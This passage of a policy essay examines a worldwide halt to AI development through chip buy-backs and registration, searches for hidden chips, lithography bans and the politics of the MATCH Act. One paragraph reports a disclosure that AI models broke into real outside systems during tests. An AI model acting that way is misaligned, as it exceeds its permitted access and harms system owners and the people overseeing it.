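after a ban: $10,000 × 10 = $100,000

Money in ten years is worth less than money now, so the real difference is smaller. At a 10% yearly discount rate, the chip would be worth about 2.6 times as much after the ban as before it. Governments that stopped production first and then bought at the new market price could pay $2.6 trillion.

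Governments could avoid most of this by fixing the price at its level before the announcement. American law offers some support. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court held that landowners were not entitled to an increase in value that the government's own project had caused. The research halt would also help a little by releasing many chips and pushing rents down. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and running its models in 2025. Sevilla found that demand for running models has been growing much faster than supply, so the relief might be short. A fixed price should work well for Microsoft or Google, which cannot hide their data centres, but badly for someone with a hidden rack of GPUs and a buyer willing to pay $50,000 for each. To get those chips, governments would need to offer the premium and make punishment a real risk.

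Owners would also hand in their worst chips first. A flat payment of $10,000 per chip would attract old V100s. About eight of these match one H100, so governments would pay about $80,000 for every H100-equivalent they removed. No owner would give up a GB200 for $10,000. New Zealand dealt with a similar problem in its gun buyback after the 2019 Christchurch attack by paying 95% of a listed price for a gun in nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. A chip programme could pay by measured speed and condition, and require large owners to surrender their newest chips first. This would nearly solve the problem for data centres, since inspectors can compare each delivery with the owner's inventory. It would work less well for small owners, who can leave their best chips off the inventory.

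Broken chips are also worth buying, because repairers would otherwise use their parts, including memory, to keep other chips running. Scher and colleagues propose that governments buy them at a reduced price and count every broken chip as working until inspectors certify that it has been destroyed. Their treaty would also bar owners from salvaging or reselling the parts without permission.

Hoarding is the hardest of these problems because governments cannot negotiate a worldwide ban in secret. The economist Wallace Mullin argued in 2001 that gun buy-backs can increase the number of guns people own, since a guaranteed buyer makes owning one less risky. Chip buyers would have a stronger motive to stock up because they would also expect a shortage. If sales kept up their recent growth and the stock reached about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, roughly 11 million of those arrived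 in the last three months of the year. At that pace, three months' notice would add $220 billion to the cost of a buy-back even if nobody hoarded.

Governments could announce that they will pay only for chips delivered before a date already past, and freeze all transfers on the day of the announcement. That would remove the profit from buying chips to sell them back. It would not deter people who wanted to use the chips, or a government that secretly stockpiled them before signing an agreement. To limit that kind of buying, governments would have to stop deliveries quickly and search the previous year's sales records. These measures would be only partly effective, and less so the longer negotiations last.

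### What gun and uranium purchases achieved

Australia's gun buy-back is the best-known compulsory buy-back programme. After a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur in April 1996, the federal and state governments banned most semi-automatic rifles, semi-automatic shotguns and pump-action shotguns. Owners had about a year to hand them in. The government paid them from a published price list and raised the money by temporarily increasing a health tax. It bought about 640,000 guns for A$304 million, or roughly A$475 each. Owners who kept a banned gun after the deadline risked prosecution.

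By the lowest estimates, Australia's buyback removed about a fifth of the country's guns. Nobody knows how many banned guns stayed hidden, because several states had not registered rifles and shotguns before 1996. Researchers also disagree about the effect on deaths. Leigh and Neill (2010) found that gun suicides fell most in the states that bought back the most guns. Chapman and colleagues (2016) found that gun deaths fell faster after the reform, but so did suicides and homicides that didn't involve guns, and they could not say how much of the change was due to the new laws. Australia also kept importing guns of the types that remained legal, and by the mid-2010s it had about as many guns as before. In a chip programme, new chips would not replace the collected ones in this way if the production ban held.

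Voluntary buy-backs in American cities have done much worse. Police typically offer a small payment or a gift card and ask no questions. Seattle paid $50 a gun in 1992 and collected less than 1% of the guns estimated to be in the city's homes. Kuhn and colleagues (2002) found that guns bought back in Milwaukee were more often old, small-calibre revolvers than those used in killings there. Ferrazares, Sabia and Anderson (2021) studied city programmes from 1991 to 2015 and found no evidence that they reduced gun crime. Residents could replace anything they sold, and people who intended to use a gun had no reason to sell it.

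Uranium is a more encouraging case. In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian weapons, enough for about 20,000 warheads. Russian plants diluted it into reactor fuel, and an American company sold the fuel to power stations. For years it supplied about a tenth of American electricity. Inspectors measured the uranium at the Russian plants, and Russia could check that the Americans used it only as fuel. Disputes over money interrupted deliveries in the late 1990s, and in 2002 the two sides moved to a price that followed the market. The last shipment arrived in 2013, on schedule, and Russia earned about $17 billion.

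Buying chips from large data centres would resemble the uranium deal, since there are few sellers, good records and a product that inspectors can count. Collecting gaming cards and small hidden stocks would resemble collecting guns from American homes. Companies and universities with a few hundred chips fall between these cases, and Australia's combination of a price list, a deadline and penalties would suit them fairly well.

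The uranium deal had two advantages that a chip buyback would lack. Sales of the fuel covered the cost of buying it, whereas governments would recover only the scrap value of shredded GPUs. Russia also had far more weapons uranium than it needed and was desperate for money, while the companies that own AI chips are very rich and want more chips.

### Gathering chips instead of buying them

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI would leave chips with their owners but control where they are. Owners would have to keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, at a monitored site. Chips would count as one group if they were in the same place, linked by fast connections, or working together on the same task.

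Each country would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, gather them at declared sites and submit a register with serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership. Owners of groups smaller than about 1,000 H100-equivalents would have to send their chips to a bigger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers already do.

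Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s because it would hardly affect ordinary people. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and matching them would take about 48 RTX 4090 cards. Training on 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations, the size that needs approval, and two years to reach the prohibited size of 10^24. Scher and colleagues expect the limit to be hard to enforce and say that governments might have to lower it to 8.

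The main weakness is that someone could keep many permitted groups of chips in different places and train on all of them together. The treaty forbids this, but each group would look legal from outside. Sixty-three groups of 16 H100-equivalents make about 1,000 in total, enough for a training run to reach the prohibited size in 12 days if slow connections between the groups did not delay it. Those connections are a serious handicap today, though researchers are working on ways to reduce it.

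Collecting the chips would cost governments far less than buying them because owners could keep earning money from them. But it would require inspectors for decades, and a country that expelled them would have its chips ready to use. Governments could combine the two approaches by collecting the chips first, then buying and destroying them over several years, starting with the newest. Collecting them first would help because a buy-back needs an accurate register, and inspectors already in the data centres would make hoarding harder.

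### Finding hidden chips

The first place to look for undeclared chips is sales records. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well governments could find such chips. It notes that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributes 1.1 million to owners in China. Smaller companies, known and unknown, have the rest. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this too, leaving around a million, or about 5% of the total, unaccounted for.

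A million hidden H100s could still repeat the training run for Grok 4 in 15 days, based on the previous section's estimate that the run took about 15 million chip-days. But they would draw about a gigawatt, as much as a large power station produces, so an owner would have to spread them across many smaller sites to hide them.

Smaller sites are harder to see and slower to train with. The table combines the visible signs that Koopmanschap and Barten describe with the training times and deadlines of Scher and colleagues:

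| H100-equivalents at one site | What an observer would notice | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Deadline for finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Huge power lines and cooling plant | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or large chillers on a small building | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 117 days | Day 100 |
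| 16 | Nothing unusual | 2 years | Year 2 |

Satellites can reliably find only the data centres in the top two rows of the table. A program that searches satellite images for data centres found every one in its test sample above 10 megawatts (about 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten say that this limit comes from one open study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that governments could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners tried to conceal them. According to the table, a single site of 10,000 could break the treaty's training limit in little more than a day.

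Electricity records can also miss AI chips. A site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use at least as much. Larger sites can be hard to tell apart from other industries that run day and night, such as cryptocurrency mining and aluminium smelting, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit every aluminium smelter to check that it has not become a data centre.

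Because of such difficulties, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for data centres. To find chips that have already disappeared, investigators would have to rely mostly on people and paperwork. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that data centres need many specialised parts besides chips, so suppliers' records could reveal a hidden one. Baker and colleagues doubt that inspections and records would find a site that was underwater or very well guarded. Scher and colleagues also propose interviewing the technicians who install cooling systems, rewarding whistleblowers and having police pose as buyers of smuggled chips. They estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, and want investigators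 to watch the repair trade there too.

New chips could report their own location. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require companies to verify that advanced AI chips stay in authorised places. Nvidia objects to backdoors, kill switches and spyware in its products. *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page by the bill's supporters, says the bill's text forbids all three. Location checks would help little with old chips, because owners could refuse the software update that adds them.

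A production ban would make the search much easier in one respect. If no new chips can reach hidden sites, Koopmanschap and Barten argue, governments need to find only those that existed when the agreement began. Any stock that investigators missed would shrink each year as its chips failed. If a treaty kept fabs open, a smuggler could keep replacing the failed chips.

### Whether collecting chips would require a surveillance state

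Some critics fear whoever would collect the chips more than the chips themselves. One, who helped advise the US government on AI chip export controls, accepts some controls but argues that severe ones could themselves cause a catastrophe. Whoever ran a worldwide system of chip control would have enormous power, and many democracies are already weakening. The critic thinks that if a government used that power to make its rule permanent, the result could be worse than human extinction, because it could involve vast suffering.

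The same critic rejects the comparison with uranium. Governments can monitor reactors without monitoring the people who use the electricity, but users run their work directly on AI chips, and the same chip can be used by a hospital, a film studio or a weapons programme. The critic spent months looking for a technical way to block only the dangerous uses while keeping everyone else's work private, and concluded that there probably isn't one.

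Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, answered similar complaints about Plan A by comparing it to the controls on medicines such as Xanax. Pharmacies record each sale in a database, but most people never notice. He admits that the system annoys doctors and patients and sometimes causes shortages. Under Plan A, a laptop owner would not need a licence. He concedes that the plan has some drawbacks, including a ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. He also points out that people already accept a lot of monitoring. Banks check their customers' transactions, and OpenAI staff discussed whether to report a ChatGPT user who later killed eight people in Canada.

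The comparison with medicines works well for a few hundred large data centres, whose owners already deal with many regulators. It does not answer the worry about power, because Plan A would eventually let the American or Chinese government stop the chips in any registered data centre, whereas a drug inspector cannot shut down the pharmaceutical industry. Scher and colleagues, who propose their own treaty, accept that governments could abuse it and suggest international control, narrow powers and openness as safeguards. They also argue that the present course is riskier, because a handful of people at one company could end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument will persuade only readers who think someone could build a superintelligence fairly soon and keep it under control.

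Buying and destroying chips avoids part of the objection, because officials need to know what people are computing only while the chips exist. But destruction would concentrate power if governments exempted their own chips. An army that kept 100,000 GPUs while everyone else gave theirs up would gain a great deal, so the programme would also have to cover military and intelligence agencies, which inspectors would find hardest to check.

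The search for the last hidden chips poses the greatest danger to ordinary people. Alexander himself mentions that the ban on cocaine led to police raids without warning and street searches. A smuggled GPU would become more valuable every year after production ended, and officials would be tempted to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues say it would be wrong to monitor consumer computers even if governments could. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents keeps the search out of nearly all homes, and writing that limit into law would protect people better than trusting officials to stop there. Some hidden chips would survive, and only the research halt would keep their owners from developing a more capable AI.

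## Getting governments to adopt the ban and keep it

At least seven governments would have to agree to close fabs and collect chips. The United States and China lead in AI, while the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control most of the machines, parts and fabs. All seven spend public money to help their chip industries grow.

### What each country would give up

The table assumes a ban on both EUV and immersion DUV machines.

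| Country | What it would have to do | What it would lose |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Stop making light sources and other parts for ASML, close its leading fabs, halt its AI companies | Its lead in AI, in which four companies plan up to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026 |
| China | Give up its immersion machines and its new lithography industry, admit inspectors | More than twenty years of work towards making its own chips |
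| Netherlands | Stop most of ASML's production | Most of the business of a company worth over $700 billion |
| Germany | Stop Zeiss and TRUMPF from supplying ASML | Exports, and many of the chips its carmakers use |
| Taiwan | Close most of TSMC's fabs | Most of TSMC's $120 billion in yearly sales |
| South Korea | Close most of Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs | Much of an industry that earned about 24% of its exports in 2025 |
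| Japan | Stop Nikon's immersion machines, close its advanced fabs | Exports, and a start-up that has received over ¥1.7 trillion in public money |

Taiwan would lose the most for its size. TSMC said AI accelerators brought in a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue, or around $22 billion. Its EUV fabs brought in roughly $70 billion, so even an EUV-only ban would cost TSMC about three times as much as an order to stop making AI chips. That ratio has probably fallen since, because TSMC's AI chip sales are growing faster than its other sales.

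Many Taiwanese believe their fabs also protect them from China, because countries that depend on the fabs have a reason to help if China attacks. The policy analyst Anton Leicht mentions this "silicon shield" in *L'Europe détient la clef de la course à l'IA* (2026). A treaty would have to offer Taiwan some other form of security. It would also have to cover a government that most countries do not recognise. Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States, which is a precedent.

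*Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) reports that ASML's value passed $700 billion in June 2026. That is about half of what the Dutch economy produces in a year. *Where is Europe's AI boom?* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Dutch machinery output in September was 43% higher than a year earlier, largely because of ASML. Germany has promised €5 billion towards a fab in Dresden that TSMC is building with three European companies. The fab will make "28 nm" to "12 nm" chips for carmakers and other manufacturers, and a ban on immersion lithography machines would rule out all of these chips. The US government has owned about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, so it would be closing fabs it partly owns.

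China's interests are harder to judge. Because the United States has most of the world's AI computing power, a halt would hold back China's main rival more than China itself. But the Chinese government has made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal, and its chipmakers are still buying foreign machines as fast as they can. They imported 95 DUV machines in 2025, according to TrendForce's *U.S. May Push Near-Total ASML China Ban on DUV Sales and Servicing* (2026). Chinese leaders would also have to believe that the United States was really stopping and that the ban wasn't just a new way to keep China behind.

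Whether a government would accept such losses depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. A government that expected superintelligence to cause human extinction would consider the losses small, but none of the seven has said it expects this.

### The MATCH Act, a much smaller restriction

The US Congress has spent most of 2026 on a far milder measure, which gives some idea of the resistance a ban would meet. Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April. The House text, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would stop sales of all immersion DUV machines to China "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", closing the loophole that kept the NXT:1980i legal. It would also end servicing at advanced Chinese fabs and at all fabs of certain companies, including Huawei and SMIC. Servicing includes remote repairs,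 software updates, training and advice.

American allies would get 150 days to adopt the same rules, and US officials could extend this once by up to 90 days. If an ally did not comply, the US government would apply its own rules to any of that country's machines that contained American technology, as nearly everything ASML builds does. The bill exempts existing foreign-owned fabs in China and would expire after five years. Under the Senate version, the United States would also stop restricting a type of tool if China could meet 75% of its own demand for it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers aim to ban export of DUV chipmaking and etching tools*.

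ASML would lose a lot of money but stay in business. Critics of the bill usually put the lost servicing revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, but IO+, a Dutch technology news site, reports in *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) that up to $9 billion in total sales could be at risk. TrendForce reports that China's share of ASML's machine sales had already fallen from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. A worldwide ban would end most of the servicing revenue and, by the estimate used earlier, about $18 billion a year in sales of new EUV and immersion machines.

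ASML and its defenders argue that the bill would fail because the Chinese would learn to repair and copy the machines they have. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, adds that the machines it can still sell in China use technology about ten years old. Critics also expect retaliation. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, foreign companies can face heavy penalties for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions, so ASML might be unable to follow American law without breaking Chinese law.

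The Dutch government has fought the bill hard. Prime Minister Jetten and the trade minister, Sjoerdsma, promised to do "everything in their power" to get it scrapped, and *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) reports that even the Dutch royal family lobbied against it. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said Europe's own export controls were effective and there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU tells Washington not to impose its China chip restrictions on Europe* (2026). He wants allies to decide on restrictions jointly.

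In November 2026 the bill looked likely to become part of the annual US defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By early December it looked as if it might be delayed until 2027, because Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and needed changes first, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Gallego still expected enough support for further limits on China. Sjoerdsma was due in Washington on 9 and 10 December to argue against the bill. After eight months it had still not become law, even though it restricts only one country and leaves ASML most of its customers.

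### Why the bill is an imperfect guide

The bill's supporters want the opposite of a halt. In *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (Office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, 2026), Representative Maggie Goodlander describes the aim as "winning the AI race against China", and several other supporters say much the same. Representative John Mannion wants to protect American memory chip manufacturing, and Micron is planning a huge complex of memory fabs in his part of New York state. A lithography ban would close the industry these politicians are trying to protect, so few of them would vote for it.

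The arguments for the bill also do not carry over well to a worldwide ban. FDD Action (2026), a Washington advocacy group, supports the bill because DUV machines are "the single most controllable choke point in China's AI supply chain". This suggests a ban could be enforced, but it doesn't show whether Americans would accept the same restriction. Some sponsors also complain that American toolmakers face stricter rules than Dutch and Japanese ones. A worldwide ban would treat all toolmakers alike, but it would close their most profitable business.

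Some of this opposition would not apply to a treaty, though. The Dutch cabinet objects to the US government deciding what Dutch companies may export, and that objection would be much weaker against a treaty the Netherlands had helped to write. Chinese retaliation would not be a problem if China had signed. Reiners adds that European governments have no wish to undermine Chinese AI and benefit from the competition it gives American companies. A halt that treated China and the US equally might suit them better. The opposition to the MATCH Act is therefore good evidence that governments fight hard to protect ASML's revenue, but weaker evidence of how they would respond to a request that applied to everyone.

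### A ban by the Netherlands or the European Union alone

Some writers would act without waiting for a worldwide agreement. Yglesias (2022), in *At last, an AI existential risk policy idea*, explained that ASML appealed to people worried about AI because its monopoly seemed to offer a way to regulate all AI companies at once. These companies skip inconvenient precautions, such as keeping dangerous systems disconnected from the internet, because a less careful rival might get ahead. A national law could fix this among American companies, but Chinese companies would not have to follow it.

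In 2026 the philosopher Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten proposed in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* that ASML be allowed to sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI peacefully, safely, sustainably and under democratic control. Their main target was Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip venture. An opinion piece from the same year, reportedly in the Guardian, went further and called for an EU export ban on ASML's machines to force a pause in AI development. AInauten's summary of that piece, *From Bill Gates to Bernie Sanders, most agree the AI arms race*, objects that a ban would hurt European industry first and speed up chip programmes in China and the United States.

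Van Gerven (2026) answered Maheshwari and Barten with *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* in Bits&Chips, a Dutch trade magazine. He shares their concern that AI is advancing faster than democratic oversight, but thinks only international agreements can meaningfully limit it.

Casteels, writing in Tech Policy Press, gives more detailed reasons to doubt that Europe could act alone. Less than 1% of ASML's revenue comes from Europe. An ASML division in San Diego builds the light source, so American export law applies to the machines. The EU cannot easily order a ban, because each member state sets its own export controls. The Netherlands restricted ASML in 2019 and 2023, but both times under American pressure. The Dutch also need American customers and components more than the United States needs Dutch consent. Two researchers at the Brussels think tank Bruegel partly disagree,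 arguing that the US government depends on Dutch cooperation to keep the machines out of China and that this gives the Dutch some influence.

Casteels is right about bargaining power, but his argument is weaker as an objection to a halt. American export law can forbid ASML to sell machines but cannot easily force it to build them. If the Dutch and German governments both ordered their companies to stop, no one else could supply the optics for years. The US government could respond with tariffs, or by withholding parts and AI services. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, and Europeans lost access for nearly three weeks.

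An export ban's greater weakness is that the 314 EUV machines already in fabs could keep printing AI chips. To cause a pause soon, the Dutch would also have to stop servicing those machines, which would antagonize nearly every customer. EUISS's *Tech War 2.0* (2025), from the EU's foreign policy institute, estimates that chipmakers use ASML's machines for roughly 90% of all semiconductors. Customers have reserved ASML's capacity into 2027, according to Huxiu's *欧洲做得出光刻机，为什么做不出与中美抗衡的大模型平台？* (2026), and many would sue.

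Even a ban on DUV sales to China alone would be expensive. When a think tank suggested this in 2025, James (2025) estimated in *EU considers DUV export ban* that ASML would lose a quarter of its revenue and that China would work harder to replace ASML.

Most Europeans who want to use ASML as leverage also want more AI. Leicht complains that Taiwan and the United States get most of the benefit from European machines. Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS*, would withhold ASML's machines from the United States unless Europeans get access to the best American models, and would turn to China if that failed. Caudron, in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race*, is closer to the supporters of a halt because he thinks Europe should stop trying to build the most powerful models. But he wants Europeans to put AI to better use, which requires chips.

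A Dutch or EU ban would probably work best as a threat during treaty negotiations. The threat would be credible only if the Dutch government were prepared to lose much of its largest technology company.

### What the public seems to want

Polls suggest that most Americans would support stopping superintelligence. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation. The question combined a temporary halt with a permanent one, and the institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Gallup, which had no position to promote, found in the same year that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed.

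Neither poll included a question about what people would give up. Respondents lose nothing by answering a question about superintelligence, whereas an immersion ban would take away modern phones and laptops. Support for the research halt is therefore poor evidence of support for a lithography ban. A poll that listed the losses under each option would be cheap and very useful to advocates, though it might find less support than they hope for.

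Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed moratorium on new data centres is the closest a prominent American politician has come to limiting AI hardware at home. He argued that AI threatens jobs, democracy, privacy and children's mental health, and that people could lose control of a superintelligence. He also read out warnings from the heads of AI companies. Opponents called him a Luddite and pro-Chinese.

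People who fear superintelligence were divided over the plan for a US law against new data centres. Some thought the delay mattered less than showing other governments, and researchers choosing a career, that the United States did not want this technology. They also thought Congress might then add further restrictions. Others thought a ban on all data centres was too broad, or worried that it would slow only the United States after American competition had already pushed China to invest more. One person replied that the United States had about five times as much AI computing power as China in mid-2025, so it could pause construction for some time and stay ahead.

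Data centres are also easier to campaign against than fabs. They employ few people once they are built, and neighbours blame them for noise, water use and higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a research project, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Fabs employ thousands of people, and politicians compete to attract them. A movement against data centres could therefore succeed without making a lithography ban any more popular, and chip companies could still send their chips to data centres abroad.

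Public alarm about AI grew in the second half of 2026. Caudron describes increasing unrest worldwide after a series of AI incidents came to light from the summer onwards. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its models had broken into real outside systems during tests. The same month, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned of human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

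It is too early to know whether public alarm about AI will last. Concern about nuclear power stayed high for years after Chernobyl, but many other scares have faded within months. People who are alarmed about AI also want different things, from protecting jobs to banning superintelligence, and hardly any of them have heard of lithography.

### Competition with China and pressure from industry

Competition with China is probably the greatest political obstacle. A president who closed American fabs while Chinese ones kept running would give up an enormous advantage for little safety. Advocates answer that they propose a treaty, which would bind neither country until both had signed. That is a good answer to the fear of stopping alone, but it does not explain how to persuade either government to start negotiating. Each may prefer to keep racing while it thinks it is ahead or hopes to catch up.

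There is some room for a deal with China. According to Reiners, President Trump has tried to keep good relations with Xi Jinping, and his administration took a relaxed approach to chip exports. But that approach came partly from commercial interests. Reiners credits Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, with persuading Trump and his cabinet almost single-handedly. The administration let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China in return for a quarter of the proceeds. A government that wants chip sales to continue may have no interest in a deal that ends them, even if it gets along with China.

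AI companies and investors also spend a lot on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees funded largely by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reported raising $125 million in 2025. It opposes much milder rules than a halt. Anthropic has given $20 million to an opposing group, which supports regulation but does not want to stop AI. A lithography ban would also draw opposition from outside the AI industry, such as from carmakers, phone companies and armed forces. A halt to research alone would face fewer opponents, which is a serious argument for leaving the machines out of the first agreement.

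### Demanding the full ban or building up to it

Supporters who favour small steps can point to the Montreal Protocol. In 1987 governments agreed only to halve their production of the main CFCs. In 1990 they agreed to end it by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought the deadline forward to 1996. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund later helped poorer members pay for the change. Governments accepted each step partly because the previous one had cost less than companies had predicted.

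That happened because chemical companies found substitutes for CFCs that they could sell. Immersion and EUV machines have no substitute that could make phone chips but not AI chips. The early steps of the ban might be fairly cheap, but the cost would rise as it reached products people use every day.

Nuclear testing is a less encouraging precedent. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Most of the public anger had been about radioactive fallout, and much of that anger faded once the tests moved underground. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. Governments did not agree on a complete ban until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force. A limit on data centres or the largest training runs could likewise satisfy the public while developers continued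 in less visible ways.

Small steps would also give chipmakers time to stockpile. IO+ reports that Chinese companies bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, while governments were debating tighter rules. Under the House version of the MATCH Act, US officials who want the extra 90 days must certify that waiting is worth the risk of more stockpiling.

Growth in the number of AI chips is the best argument against going slowly. At 2.6 times a year, three years of preparation would multiply the stock by:

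2.6 × 2.6 × 2.6 ≈ 18

On the other hand, a demand that no government accepts does not slow growth at all.

Governments could first register machines and chips, then limit how many AI chips fabs make, and retire the machines later. The limit would directly slow growth in the supply of AI chips, and would cost TSMC perhaps a fifth of its sales, while retiring the machines would cost it most of them. The limit would also be easier to reverse, so governments would still have to decide later whether to dismantle the industry. Governments could also freeze the number of lithography machines. TSMC might not mind a freeze much, because its competitors could no longer expand, but ASML would lose nearly all its sales of new machines.

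### What a crisis might change

Many people on both sides of this argument think governments will do little until something goes badly wrong, but they disagree about what should be ready by then. Those who want the full ban at once expect a disaster to make it acceptable for a short time, so they want a complete plan that politicians can adopt immediately. Those who prefer small steps expect frightened governments to use whatever institutions already exist, so they want registers and trained inspectors in place beforehand, because nobody can set those up in a few weeks.

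Germany's nuclear policy offers some support to both. In autumn 2010 the government extended the lives of the country's reactors by an average of 12 years. Within days of the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the same government ordered the oldest reactors to shut down for three months, and by the summer parliament had voted to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The accident changed minds quickly, but Germany already had a strong anti-nuclear movement and had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Most other countries with nuclear power kept it after the accident.

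The MATCH Act may be a smaller example. According to Reiners, it looked unlikely to pass until the Megaspeed scandal in November 2026, when new reports emerged about Nvidia chips smuggled to China through Singapore. Its supporters had a finished bill and could take advantage of the scandal. The scandal may have mattered less than he suggests, because TrendForce reported that the Dutch outlet NU.nl already expected in August that the Act would be added to the defence bill.

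A crisis could also make a halt harder. The scandal led Congress towards tighter restrictions on China, and the US government's order to Anthropic in June kept powerful models away from foreigners while letting Americans use them. After an AI disaster, a government might decide that it needed better AI to defend itself, particularly if it suspected a rival. Accidents that were plainly caused by systems nobody could control would help the case for a halt more than attacks by people using AI. Advocates cannot choose which kind of disaster happens, and they cannot wait for the one they expect if it is human extinction.

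### Keeping the ban

A lithography ban would need to last for decades, through many elections and changes of leader. A law is safer than a presidential order, which the next president can cancel. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that no later administration could reverse the bill's controls on its own. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* considers the transfer of power from the executive to Congress the bill's biggest change. It adds that a revised version softened some provisions but kept the immersion ban in full. However, the House version would expire after five years. Reiners also points out that the White House would still decide how strictly to enforce it. A president who disliked the ban could weaken it by appointing few inspectors.

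A treaty would bind governments more firmly than a less formal agreement, but the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds majority. Presidents can make less formal agreements without the Senate, and their successors can drop them. The United States joined the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran this way and left it three years later. Even formal treaties usually let members withdraw, often after a few months' notice. The treaty could require a longer notice period, such as two years, and require all members to let inspectors stay until it ended, though a government determined to cheat could still expel them.

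Governments would be more tempted to lift the ban as old phones and AI chips wore out. New leaders might not remember why their predecessors had been afraid, especially if the ban worked and no disaster occurred. Researchers might also announce that they had solved the safety problem, and governments would need a way to judge that claim without relying on companies that wanted to restart AI development. The treaty should therefore specify who would judge such a claim and what evidence they would need.

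Makers of dry lithography machines and older chips would profit from the ban because it would remove their strongest competitors, so they would lobby to keep it. Chemical companies that had invested in substitutes for CFCs had a similar reason to support the Montreal Protocol. But the chip and machine makers would be much smaller than the industry that lifting the ban would create, and those with the right skills might prefer to join it.

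Dismantling the machines would protect the ban better than any of these arrangements. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023, and by the 2025 election the conservative parties wanted to consider restarting some. The companies that owned them were not interested, because they had begun taking the plants apart and many of the staff had left. The conservatives won the election but did not reopen any reactors. Rebuilding lithography machines would be even harder, but a government would also have a much stronger reason to try, because it might expect the first country with new AI chips to dominate the others.
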